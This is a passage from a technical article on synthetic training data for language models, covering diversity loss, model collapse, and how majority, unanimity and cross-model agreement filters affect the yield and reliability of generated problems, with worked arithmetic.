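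Changes in wording can also make outputs look more varied than they are. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to act as a poet known for startling imagery. The effective rank of each model's responses, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which their embeddings vary, rose from 17.4 to 28.9. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. The most common idea did fall from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labelling model could classify.

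### Many problems from few seeds

Even a teacher with no preference for typical text will produce a narrow dataset if it keeps rewriting the same few problems. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* tested this by keeping the dataset at about 7,400 problems while cutting the seeds from 10% of the GSM8K training set (about 740 problems) to 0.1% (about 7). GPT-4.1 wrote 9 new versions of each seed at the 10% level and 999 at the 0.1% level. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 1.5 and told the model to be creative with names and contexts. GPT-5.2 wrote the solutions.

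They measured each dataset against a reference set with one generated problem for every problem in the GSM8K training set. Fidelity depends on how close each generated problem lies to its nearest neighbour in the reference. Diversity depends on the extra distance when the generated problems have to be spread evenly over the whole reference:

$$D = \exp\left(-\frac{W - W_{\text{near}}}{\kappa}\right)$$

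$W$ is the average distance under the best even matching, $W_{\text{near}}$ is the average distance to the nearest reference problem, and $\kappa$ is the average distance within the reference. Suppose the reference has two problems ten units apart, and both generated problems are identical to the first. Then $W_{\text{near}}$ is 0, so fidelity is perfect. An even matching must pair one of the generated problems with the far reference problem, so $W$ is 5. Since $\kappa$ is also 5 (counting each problem's zero distance to itself), $D$ is $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37.

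The researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on each dataset, and accuracy on the GSM8K test rose with the number of seeds. Across the seven datasets, accuracy had a correlation of 0.973 with diversity and −0.67 with fidelity, though the correlation with fidelity was not statistically significant. When there were few seeds, hundreds of extra versions did not make up for the missing problems.

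The experiment is better evidence that more seeds help than it is for this diversity score, since any quantity that rises steadily with the number of seeds would correlate with accuracy. Each dataset also included its seeds, so the share of human-written problems rose from 0.1% to 10%. This increase probably matters little, because the reference set had no human-written problems and trained a better student than the original GSM8K training set did, though the new solutions may explain part of that advantage. A 3-billion-parameter student also improved with more seeds, but it did well even with few, so a narrow dataset may harm a stronger student less.

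Toshniwal and colleagues found a similar effect without any rewriting. Using 6,500 different MATH questions instead of 1,000 produced the 10.5-point gain with the dataset fixed at 256,000 question-solution pairs, so each question had about 39 solutions instead of about 256. All the questions were human-written, so repetition alone explains the smaller set's lower score. Easy questions can make the repetition worse, because a teacher solves them more often and they take up more of the dataset. To prevent this, Toshniwal and colleagues select solutions so that every question is represented as equally as possible.

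### Topics, personas and selection for coverage

The direct remedy is to find more good seeds. In the OpenThoughts comparison, adding lower-ranked sources hurt performance. When seeds are scarce, developers can instead vary what they ask the teacher model to generate.

One method is to list the topics a dataset should cover and generate a fixed number of problems for each, which statisticians call stratification. In tests on human-written scientific papers and Wikipedia articles, *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* found that each added topic raised the diversity score by 0.013 to 0.025, but the tests did not involve a student model. A wide range of topics also does not ensure variety within each topic. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) generated textbook chapters from keywords drawn at random from the web, and varied the intended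 audience. Models trained only on these chapters still predicted other text notably worse than models trained on ordinary web pages.

Personas are short descriptions of invented people, such as a nurse or a farmer. The teacher writes either for these people or as them. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) cites NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas, which the company matches to real-world distributions and uses to train its Nemotron models. A persona easily changes the setting of a problem, but the nurse's problem and the farmer's may still both require multiplying two numbers and subtracting a third. The poet experiment suggests the same limit, though it used only one persona, and thousands of different ones might add more variety.

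Developers can also generate more examples than they need and keep a varied subset. In *Less is More*, Tavakkol, Springer and colleagues (2025) connect any two examples whose embeddings are similar enough. A program then repeatedly picks the example with the most neighbours that earlier picks haven't covered. To choose 50 problems out of 1,000 with a target coverage of 0.8, it looks for the strictest similarity threshold at which the 50 picks and their neighbours include 800 problems. It also limits each problem to 32 neighbours, so that one typical problem can't represent half the dataset.

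Small classifiers trained on such a selection did better than those trained on the full generated dataset. Results were best at a coverage of 0.7 to 0.9 rather than at full coverage, presumably because the examples left out were often faulty. The data came from GPT-3.5, and a newer teacher might produce fewer faulty outliers. With reasoning problems, the method may drop an outlier that is the only example of a rare technique. Agreement filters can cause a similar loss by discarding hard problems. No selection method can add a kind of problem that the teacher never wrote.

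### Model collapse

The third cause, model collapse, takes several generations of training. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines it as the decline in a model's performance as developers train each new version on more output from earlier ones. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes an early stage, in which the model loses rare kinds of data, and a late stage, in which its output no longer resembles the original data.

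The early stage can happen even if every model learns its data perfectly. Suppose that one problem in a training set of 100 needs a rare method, such as infinite descent. A perfect model learns to write such problems 1% of the time. If it writes 100 new problems, the chance that none of them needs the method is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

If developers then train the next model only on those 100 problems, it won't learn the method or generate problems that use it. The chance that the method has disappeared rises to about 73% after five generations and about 84% after ten. In the remaining cases the method has usually become more common, so its average share over many repetitions of the experiment stays at 1% even though most repetitions have lost it.

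Chance alone is likely to eliminate only very rare categories. In a set of 10,000 problems, a method with a 1% share would appear about 100 times, so the risk of losing it in one generation would be negligible. But a preference for typical outputs can remove it from a set of any realistic size. If one method had a 1% share and another had 99%, the same sharpening as before, with $\gamma = 3$, would reduce the rare method's share to about one in a million in a single step.

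#### Keeping the original data

In the example, each generation replaces the last. If developers instead keep the original 100 problems and add to them, the rare problem stays in the training data, though its share may fall. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on generated data. It also describes a high enough share of real data as critical for stability.

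Kang and colleagues used more than 1,000 training runs to measure the effect of keeping human text in the training data. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rephrased web text and two thirds original web text reached the same quality of prediction 5 to 10 times faster than original web text alone. Rephrased text alone gave no such advantage. For the generated textbooks, a mixture containing one third textbooks did better than web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture containing two thirds did worse. The experiments covered pretraining over a single generation, so the best proportions may differ for reasoning problems.

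Some theoretical results are more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving. Kang and colleagues saw no decline with rephrased text at any scale they consider foreseeable, but their textbook mixtures did show patterns the theory predicts. The disagreement is partly about definitions. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data, even if it improves in every generation.

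#### Selecting what to train on

Collapse also depends on training on everything a model writes. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, study a procedure in which a model answers each problem $k$ times and a checker keeps the correct answers. An outside source then answers the problems that the model failed. These answers join the training data, right or wrong, with a fixed total weight $\alpha$. If at least a fraction $\beta$ of them are correct, the model's error rate will very probably fall to $\varepsilon$ or below after $T$ rounds, where

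$$T \ge \frac{\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{\beta} + \frac{2\alpha}{\beta\varepsilon} + 1, \qquad k \ge \frac{2\ln T + \ln|P|}{\beta}$$

and $|P|$ is the number of problems. ($\alpha$ and $\beta$ have nothing to do with those in the formula for typicality.) With 10,000 problems, 10% of the outside answers correct, and both $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, this takes 58 rounds with 174 attempts per problem. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must be above zero, because a model that starts out wrong on every problem would otherwise never see a correct answer.

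The proof assumes that the model fits its training data exactly and that the checker never makes a mistake. A developer can come close to an error-free checker by using problems with known answers, but newly generated problems have none. The theorem applies to a fixed list of problems, so it does not guarantee that a teacher will keep writing varied new ones.

In experiments, Amin and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for five rounds on its own answers to GSM8K problems:

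| Training data | Test accuracy | Training problems solved at least once in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.9% | 62.6% |
| All of the model's answers | 15.3% | 39.3% |
| Correct answers only | 37.1% | 72.8% |
| Correct answers plus outside answers | 44.6% | 84.3% |
| Human-written solutions, one round | 36.9% | 74.4% |

Unselected answers made the model worse, as the theory of collapse predicts. Selected answers worked as well as the human-written solutions, and adding the outside answers improved the model further. These outside answers came from the original Gemma model, which made extra attempts at the unsolved problems. The new information came from the known answers that the researchers used to pick out its correct attempts.

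*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) also cites cases in which checked data did better than a full human-written dataset. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) combines selection with keeping old data. In each round, the researchers choose a limited number of new instructions from a much larger pool and have a strong model answer them. They then train the original base model, rather than the previous round's model, on everything collected so far.

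Selecting answers by correctness can still leave a model narrow. When Amin and colleagues repeated their experiment with 374 programming problems, training on correct answers alone raised the share of training problems the model solved in a single attempt from 22.7% to 62.6%. The share it solved at least once in 32 attempts barely changed, from 69.8% to 69.0%. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve, but it could not solve more problems. Adding the outside answers raised the share solved within 32 attempts to 84.0%, but made little difference to accuracy on new programming problems.

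## How agreement filters decide what to keep

A newly generated problem has no answer key like the one Amin and colleagues used, so developers compare the teacher's answers with one another. Most agreement filters follow the same steps:

1. Have the teacher solve the problem $k$ times, independently and at a temperature above zero.
2. Extract the final answer from each solution.
3. Group answers that mean the same thing, such as 1/2 and 0.5.
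4. Count the answers in each group. If the largest group has $c$ of the $k$ answers, the agreement is $g = c/k$.
5. Apply a rule to decide whether to keep the problem.
6. Store the answer from the largest group, usually with one solution that reached it.

Developers argue mostly about step 5, but mistakes in steps 2 and 3 can change the result under any rule.

### Extracting and merging answers

Suppose a teacher model solves a probability problem five times and writes 1/2 twice, 0.5 twice and 0.6 once. The agreement is 40% if a program compares the answers character by character, but 80% if it treats 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. Failing to match equivalent answers is most harmful under a unanimity filter, where one oddly formatted answer is enough to reject a sound problem.

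For the key-point method, Huang, Liu and colleagues used sympy, a symbolic mathematics library, to recognise equal fractions and decimals. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared four answer-checking programs on the same set of solutions and found that they marked different numbers of solutions correct. The report settled on a two-stage check for training rewards, which first compares the answers as text and, only if they differ, uses a tool called Math-Verify to test whether they are mathematically equal. Math-Verify can still fail on unusual formatting or on problems with several answers.

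Developers can also use a language model for these steps. In a Hugging Face discussion, one of Microsoft's phi-4 researchers explained that a second model can extract each final answer in a fixed format before the vote, and added that voting is mainly useful for mathematics and science. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha and colleagues tested a version with no separate extraction step, in which GPT-4o-mini read all the responses to a science question and listed the ones that agreed with the majority. A model can match differently worded answers that a program would treat as different, but it can also wrongly merge answers that differ in substance.

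### Majority and unanimity filters

A majority filter keeps a problem if the most common answer's share of the samples passes a threshold. *SwS* (2025), a method that generates problems in areas where the student is weak, starts from a million generated problems. It first removes multiple-choice, multi-part and proof problems, then discards any remaining problem whose most common answer appears in less than 50% of the samples.

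A unanimity filter requires $g = 1$. Manem and colleagues used one for SAND-Math, the olympiad-style dataset that DeepSeek-R1 wrote from the names of mathematical fields. The model wrote 23,437 problems, each with a solution, and then solved each problem twice more at a temperature of 0.6. A Llama model checked whether the two new answers matched. The answers matched for 17,578 problems (75.0%), and for each of these Manem and colleagues kept one of the two reasoning traces at random. They did not compare either answer with DeepSeek-R1's original solution, which they had requested only to encourage the model to write solvable problems.

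With only two samples ($k=2$), unanimity is a modest requirement. It is equivalent to any rule that requires more than half the votes, since both samples must agree. The *SwS* rule would keep every problem, because the leading answer always has at least half the votes. A developer who reports a unanimity filter without giving $k$ therefore omits most of the information about how strict it is.

The later steps of the SAND-Math pipeline reduced the dataset further:

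| Step | Problems left |
|---|---|
| Problems written | 23,437 |
| Both answers agree | 17,578 |
| Near-duplicates and benchmark questions removed | 16,281 |
| Student fails to give the stored answer | 9,211 |
| Problems resembling web content removed | 8,842 |

The fourth step removes problems that are too easy for the student, Qwen2.5-32B, but it may also raise the share of wrong stored answers. If DeepSeek-R1 gave the same wrong answer twice, a correct answer from the student won't match the stored one, so the program counts it as a failure and keeps the problem. The share also rises because the step removes problems with correct stored answers when the student can solve them.

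### Problems with several parts

Some problems written with the key-point method have two or three parts, and the samples may agree on one part but not on another. Huang, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 give ten responses and held a separate vote on each part. The result for a problem $x$ with $n$ parts is a list that they call the consensus score vector:

$$\mathrm{CSV}(x) = [c_1, c_2, \ldots, c_n]$$

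Each score $c_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and comes from the vote on part $i$. Suppose the pencil problem first asks how many pencils Maya buys and then how many she has left, and each score is the share of responses that give the most common answer. If all ten responses give 48 for the first part and six give 30 for the second, the vector is [1.0, 0.6].

Huang, Liu and colleagues compared two ways of applying a threshold to these scores. Full-voting keeps a problem only if every part reaches the threshold, while semi-voting requires only one part to reach it. At a threshold of 0.7, full-voting would discard the two-part pencil problem, and semi-voting would keep it along with its doubtful second answer. For single-part problems, semi-voting keeps the most popular answer.

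They chose semi-voting with a threshold of 0.1, based on the scores of students trained on each version. This setting is very lenient, because the most popular of ten answers always has at least a tenth of the votes. It still reduced the data by 46.7% compared with keeping every answer, and most of that reduction must have come from dropping minority answers rather than whole problems.

Solutions to the problems generated from GSM8K seeds were filtered by checking their calculations rather than by voting. The teacher wrote three solutions with explicit calculations, and any that contained a wrong calculation were removed. This check would catch 4 × 12 = 46. It would miss 4 × 12 + 18 = 66, where the arithmetic is right but the 18 pencils Maya gave away should be subtracted.

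### Using the answer written with the problem

SAND-Math ignored the teacher's first solution, which may contain useful evidence. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues use that solution in a rule called Answer-Consistency. The teacher writes a problem with a target answer, then solves the problem $K$ times without seeing that answer. The rule keeps the problem only if the most common of the $K$ answers matches the target.

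A mismatch can mean that the written problem omits a condition the teacher relied on, that the target is wrong, or that the problem is too hard. The rule discards the problem in all three cases.

An earlier version of this idea, roundtrip consistency, comes from research on questions about short passages of text. One model writes a question for a chosen answer, another model answers the question, and the pair stays in the dataset if the answers match. *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* (2020) reports that this filter also discarded questions with good answers. The remedy was to write two questions for each answer and filter them separately, giving each answer two chances to stay in the dataset.

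### Discarding problems because every answer agrees

Developers sometimes reject a problem because all the answers generated for it agree. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024) describes filtering questions from websites and forums to use as seeds for phi-4. The developers generated several answers to each question and discarded it if they all agreed, because it was probably too easy. They also discarded questions whose answers were entirely inconsistent, because those were probably too hard or ambiguous. For the remaining questions, they used the most common answer in place of a known correct answer when they later selected solutions.

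This filter differs from SAND-Math's partly in purpose. Manem and colleagues used agreement to decide whether an answer was trustworthy, and tested difficulty later with a different model. Abdin and colleagues used one vote to judge both trustworthiness and difficulty, so their filter removes the questions whose answers have the most support.

The table shows four rules applied to the pencil problem, assuming ten samples and a teacher that wrote the correct answer, 30, along with the problem.

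| Sampled answers | Majority (at least 50%) | Unanimity | Answer-Consistency | Phi-4 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 ten times | Keep | Keep | Keep | Discard |
| 30 seven times, 66 three times | Keep | Discard | Keep | Keep |
| 30 four times, six different wrong answers | Discard | Discard | Keep | Keep |
| 66 ten times | Keep, storing 66 | Keep, storing 66 | Discard | Discard |

In the last row, the teacher makes a self-consistent error, giving the same wrong answer on every sample. The unanimity filter keeps this answer, even though it is the strictest of the four filters in the two middle rows. Answer-Consistency rejects it only because the teacher got the answer right when writing the problem. If the teacher had made the same mistake then, Answer-Consistency would have kept 66 too.

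### Checking an existing answer key

When a collected problem already has a reference answer, developers can use agreement to check that answer for mistakes. For its reasoning model *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral sampled 16 solutions to each mathematics problem from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. The company removed the easiest problems and those the model never solved, then removed problems where a majority of the samples agreed on an answer that contradicted the reference.

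That last rule treats the model's majority answer as more trustworthy than the answer key. It should remove many faulty keys, but it will also remove a sound problem if the model usually makes one particular mistake on it and only occasionally gets it right. Such a problem would have been useful for correcting that mistake.

*Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) describes a weaker requirement. A 30-billion-parameter model attempts each problem eight times, and the problem stays if at least one attempt matches the reference answer. This step is mainly a check on the problem and that answer. A much smaller model then makes eight attempts, and problems it always or never solves are removed, which leaves about 51,800. This second step measures whether a problem is at a useful level of difficulty.

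*DeepMath-103K* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) started with 2,869,000 existing questions, many from mathematics forum discussions with no standard answer format. The researchers removed benchmark questions and easy questions, then had DeepSeek-R1 solve each remaining question three times. According to a survey, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), they kept a question only if all three final answers were identical. About 95,000 questions survived all the stages, so the agreement filter accounts for only part of the reduction. The researchers stored all three reasoning traces, which gives developers several solutions per problem for fine-tuning. The whole process took 127,000 GPU-hours and cost $138,000 in GPT-4o fees.

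### Agreement between different models

Developers may collect answers from several models to catch mistakes that one model makes on every sample. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) defines cross-model consensus as the most common answer from $M$ independently trained models, and measures confidence by the share of models that gave it. The counting is the same as in self-consistency, but the extra models help only if they make different mistakes.

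The models can come from the same developer. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) measured agreement between question-answering models trained with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in training). Such models differ much less than models with different architectures and training data.

*SciLENS* (2026), a system for answering scientific questions, has a stricter rule. For every generated question, a program draws four models at random from a pool of twenty. Each model searches for evidence, then judges whether the proposed answer is correct and whether it is the only correct answer. The second check is meant to catch ill-posed questions. The question stays only if all four approve on both points.

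Drawing the models at random makes the result depend partly on luck. If three of the twenty models would reject a faulty question, the chance that a panel of four includes none of them is

$$\binom{17}{4}\Big/\binom{20}{4} = \frac{2380}{4845} \approx 0.49$$

The question would therefore pass about half the time. Asking all twenty models would catch it but take five times as much compute. The verifiers also judge a proposed answer instead of solving the question themselves, so a plausible wrong answer might influence all of them.

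Agreement filters can be used on labels as well as solutions. *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting harmful requests in finance, healthcare and law, used three models to assign each of 26,460 generated examples to a category of harm. It kept the examples that at least two models put in the same category and discarded the other 1,267 (4.8%).

### Comparing what programs do

Two correct programs can look completely different, so developers run them on the same inputs and compare the outputs. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes an early, strict version of this check. The developers altered existing test inputs and ran 30 solutions known to be correct on each new input. They kept the input only if all 30 outputs matched. Since the solutions were correct, disagreement probably meant that the altered input broke the problem's rules.

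Generated problems have no solutions known to be correct. For *rStar-Coder* (2025), Microsoft researchers therefore checked the programs and the test outputs against each other:

1. GPT-4o writes one function that generates inputs of a chosen size and another that checks whether an input obeys the problem's constraints.
2. A program runs these functions to produce valid inputs, from tiny ones to some with around 100,000 elements.
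3. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, writes several solutions, and the program runs each of them on every input.
4. If a majority of the solutions give the same outputs on all the inputs, the researchers accept both the outputs and those solutions.

This check is harder to pass by accident than a vote on a single number, because wrong programs would have to fail in the same way on every input. The researchers found that 96.8% of the resulting output labels were correct. About 24% of the generated problems passed, but the rate depended heavily on the seeds. It was 33% for problems based on AtCoder contests and only 7% for those based on LeetCode. The problems that failed may have been unsolvable, or just too hard for a majority of QwQ-32B's programs to agree.

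*X-Coder* (2026) describes voting on each input separately, so different programs can form the majority on different inputs. In a test on problems with known outputs, voting among eight programs gave a 5.27% false-positive rate, and sampling more programs made the labels more accurate.

A test with a correct expected output is still a poor test if every program passes it, because it can't separate good programs from bad ones. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) first keeps the inputs on which most of the reference solutions agree, then favors those that expose the most incorrect solutions. This leaves about 60 tests per problem.

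In *EvoSyn*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model repeatedly revise a scoring program to find a good way to score tests. In the best version for programming problems, a solution's quality is the fraction of tests it passes. A test's score is the average quality of the solutions that pass it minus the average quality of those that fail it. If the passing solutions average 0.85 and the failing ones 0.15, the test scores 0.70. Du and colleagues then discard any problem whose tests produce no difference in ranking, because the problem is probably trivial or the tests unreliable. The method takes a lot of computation, since 16 solutions and 16 tests require 256 runs for each problem.

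### Two opposite meanings of "consensus filter"

In older research on mislabelled data, a consensus filter is lenient. The term comes from Brodley and Friedl's *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (1999). They trained three classifiers on part of a labelled dataset and had them predict the labels of the rest. Their majority filter deletes an example if more than half of the classifiers predict a different label from the one it has. Their consensus filter deletes it only if all of them do, so the example is kept if even one classifier predicts its existing label.

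A unanimity filter for generated problems works the other way round, because a single dissenting answer is enough to delete the problem. Suppose that each of three classifiers has a 20% chance of rejecting a correct label and a 20% chance of accepting a wrong one, and that their errors are independent. The filters then make these mistakes:

| Filter | Correct labels deleted | Wrong labels kept |
|---|---|---|
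| Consensus (delete if all three reject) | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Majority (delete if at least two reject) | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Unanimity (keep only if all three accept) | 48.8% | 0.8% |

Brodley and Friedl recommend the consensus filter when data is scarce and the majority filter when it is plentiful. Their consensus filter discards an example only when every classifier disagrees with its label. A reader who takes "consensus" in the modern sense, which is to keep an example only when all agree, would get this advice backwards. Brodley and Friedl also warn that a correct but exceptional example can look mislabelled. An unusually hard problem can fail an agreement filter for much the same reason.

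Papers still use these terms inconsistently. *ExpGuard* calls its rule a "strict consensus protocol", although two out of three votes are enough. It is safest to check how many votes a rule requires to keep an example and how many to delete it.

### Open-ended tasks

A request for a short story or for advice has no single final answer, so an agreement filter has no matching answers to count. One option is to judge the responses instead. For part of phi-4's fine-tuning data, Abdin and colleagues generated several responses to each prompt and had a language model help select the best one. But this doesn't show whether the prompt was worth keeping.

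Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues filter the prompts with a method called Rejecting Instruction Preferences, or RIP. A model writes $K$ responses to each prompt, and a reward model gives each response a score $r_j$. The prompt's own score is the lowest of these:

$$s(x) = \min_{j=1,\ldots,K} r_j$$

If three responses to one prompt score 7, 7 and 7, and three responses to another score 10, 10 and 4, the second prompt has the higher average. RIP ranks the first prompt higher because its lowest score is 7, compared with 4 for the second. A low minimum suggests that the prompt is confusing enough that the model sometimes gets it wrong.

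The original method applies one threshold to all prompts. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues found that this changed the mix of topics, because typical scores differ between topics. They therefore had the teacher write 32 new prompts from each pair of seeds and kept only the one with the highest RIP score, so 5,000 pairs of seeds produced 5,000 prompts.

RIP does not test whether independent attempts reach the same conclusion, and it stores no answer that could be checked later. If all the responses to a medical question contain the same false claim and the reward model still rates them highly, the prompt gets a high score. Features unrelated to accuracy can also affect the score. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues had to correct for length when they selected responses for training, because automatic judges often rate longer ones higher. They used the same reward model, Athene-RM-8B, to choose the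 prompts and then to decide which responses the student should be trained to favour, so any bias in that model could affect the data twice.

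## What unanimity does to reliability and yield: the arithmetic

Requiring sixteen matching answers instead of two makes the dataset smaller, and it can raise the share of wrong answers rather than lower it. Both effects depend on how often the teacher gives each possible answer to each problem.

### The chance that every sample agrees

Let $q_i(a)$ be the probability that one sample on problem $i$ ends with answer $a$. On the pencil problem, a teacher might give the correct answer, 30, in 90% of samples and 66 in the other 10%. Four samples all give 30 with probability $0.9^4$, about 65.6%, and all give 66 with probability $0.1^4$, or 0.01%. They can't agree in any other way, so the chance of unanimity is the sum of the two. For $k$ samples and any number of possible answers, it is

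$$U_i(k) = \sum_a q_i(a)^k$$

The yield, or the share of $n$ problems that a unanimity filter keeps, is on average

$$Y(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i(k)$$

The reliability is the share of kept problems whose stored answer is correct. If $a_i^*$ is the correct answer to problem $i$, then in a large pool it is very close to

$$R(k) = \frac{\sum_i q_i(a_i^*)^k}{\sum_i U_i(k)}$$

With one sample per problem, no answers can disagree, so the yield is 100% and the reliability, the share of kept answers that are correct, is the teacher's average accuracy. An ill-posed problem never adds to the number of correct answers kept, but it adds to the total kept whenever the teacher tends to settle on one answer, which lowers reliability.

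*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) discusses pass^k, the chance that an AI agent succeeds on all $k$ attempts at a task. For one problem, this equals $q_i(a_i^*)^k$. Evaluators can estimate it because they know which attempts succeeded, but a developer without an answer key can estimate only the denominator of $R(k)$.

The denominator is at least cheap to estimate, because one large batch of samples gives the yield for every smaller $k$. If answer $a$ appears $c_a$ times in $m$ samples, the fraction of all possible sets of $k$ samples that agree is

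$$\sum_a \binom{c_a}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

If 15 of 16 samples match, for example, 75% of the possible sets of four are unanimous.

### Independent samples that share a mistake

Raising $q_i(a)$ to the power $k$ assumes that the samples are independent. This is accurate for a single problem, because repeated draws from a fixed model with the same prompt and settings are independent, as Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. But they are independent only given the problem, and a misconception that the teacher has learned will affect all of them.

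Across a pool of problems, the samples are not independent, since a correct first answer suggests that the problem is easy and that the second answer will be correct too. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, uses $Q$ for the chance of a correct answer on a randomly chosen problem. Two samples for the same problem are both correct with probability $\mathbb{E}[Q^2]$, which is larger than $(\mathbb{E}[Q])^2$ unless every problem is equally difficult.

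Engineers met the same difficulty long before language models, when they hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) uses two coins to explain why such programs fail together. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails in 26% of trials rather than the 25% expected if they were independent. The gap grows quickly when difficulty varies more. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a vote among five programs made failure about a hundred times rarer, while a calculation that assumed independence predicted it would be more than a hundred thousand times rarer.

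### A pool of 1,000 problems

An invented pool makes the effect on a dataset easier to see. Suppose a teacher writes 1,000 problems:

- 600 are easy, and each sample is correct 95% of the time.
- 250 are hard, and each sample is correct 50% of the time.
- 150 are misleading. Each sample gives the same wrong answer 98% of the time and the correct answer 2% of the time.

On the easy and hard problems, no two wrong answers ever coincide. A unanimity filter would then keep the following numbers of problems on average:

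| Samples ($k$) | Easy kept | Hard kept | Misleading kept | Yield | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 250 | 150 | 100% | 69.8% |
| 2 | 541.5 | 62.5 | 144.1 | 74.8% | 80.7% |
| 4 | 488.7 | 15.6 | 138.4 | 64.3% | 78.5% |
| 8 | 398.1 | 1.0 | 127.6 | 52.7% | 75.8% |
| 16 | 264.1 | 0.004 | 108.6 | 37.3% | 70.9% |

At $k=2$, the filter keeps $600 \times 0.95^2 = 541.5$ easy problems and $250 \times 0.5^2 = 62.5$ hard ones, all with correct answers. It also keeps $150 \times 0.98^2 = 144.06$ misleading problems with the wrong answer and 0.06 with the correct one. The reliability is $604.06/748.12$, or 80.7%.

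Requiring a second sample to agree is worthwhile, but requiring the next fourteen to agree as well halves the dataset and brings reliability almost back to its unfiltered level. Figures in this range also occur with real models. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* reports that GPT-6.1-sol gave the same answer in all eight presentations of 80.9% of its questions, and was right on 78.5% of those.

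Someone who knew only the teacher's average accuracy would expect far better. For questions with two possible answers, Sasahara and colleagues give the chance that $k$ unanimous answers are correct as

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

where $p$ is the chance that one answer is correct. Putting in the pool's average of 0.698 gives 96.6% at $k=4$ and more than 99.999% at $k=16$. The formula is right for a single question, but the average of a mixed pool is not the accuracy on any problem in it, and Sasahara and colleagues warn against using it that way.

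*Constructing Structured Decision Sources for Consensus-Based Pseudo-Label Learning* (2026) gives a similar calculation, only as intuition, in which each agreeing source multiplies the odds that a label is correct by at least a fixed factor. The calculation assumes that the sources are independent once we know whether the label is correct. Samples from one teacher break that assumption badly. In the invented pool, when the first answer is wrong, the second repeats it 48% of the time. When the first two give the same wrong answer, the third repeats it 98% of the time, because only misleading problems are left.

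The developer also cannot judge reliability from the yield or the votes. Suppose the answer the teacher gives 98% of the time on the 150 misleading problems were correct. The votes and every yield in the table would stay the same, but the reliability at $k=2$ would be above 99.9%.

### Why more samples can lower reliability

The answers that each extra sample removes explain the rise and fall. With one sample per problem, 302 of the 1,000 stored answers are wrong. Requiring a second matching answer removes about 158 of these, including every scattered error, since none of those can repeat. It also removes about 94 correct answers.

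After that, the only wrong answers left are to the misleading problems, and they are the most likely to survive further sampling. With each additional sample, 98% of them remain, compared with 95% of the correct answers to easy problems and 50% of those to hard ones. Going from two samples to four discards about 100 correct answers and fewer than 6 wrong ones.

Requiring one more sample to agree raises reliability only if it removes a larger share of the wrong answers in the kept set than of the correct ones. With enough samples, the filter keeps only the problems that the teacher answers most consistently, whether correctly or not. In this pool, those are the misleading problems. At $k=64$ the filter keeps 6.4% of the problems, and only 35% of their answers are correct.

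*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found the same pattern in police line-ups. Its model assumes a small chance that a line-up is biased, so that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not the suspect is guilty. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Witnesses at a fair line-up sometimes make mistakes, so a long run of unanimous witnesses suggests that the line-up is biased. Similarly, the share of misleading problems rises from 15% in the original pool to 29% among those that survive sixteen samples.

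A single change to the pool can also make more samples help a great deal. The table compares the original reliability with that of two variants. In one, the teacher gives the common wrong answer to misleading problems 80% of the time instead of 98%, and the other 18% of samples scatter across different answers. In the other, the teacher is correct on easy problems 99% of the time instead of 95%.

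| Samples ($k$) | Original pool | Common wrong answer at 80% | Easy problems at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.8% | 69.8% | 72.2% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 86.3% | 81.9% |
| 4 | 78.5% | 89.1% | 81.1% |
| 8 | 75.8% | 94.1% | 81.3% |
| 16 | 70.9% | 98.4% | 82.5% |

With the less stable wrong answer, sixteen samples give nearly clean data, though the yield falls to 27%. With the better teacher, reliability dips and then recovers, because the advantage of 99% over 98% grows with each added sample. The recovery is very slow, and even a hundred samples per problem would bring reliability only to 92%, with a yield of 24%.

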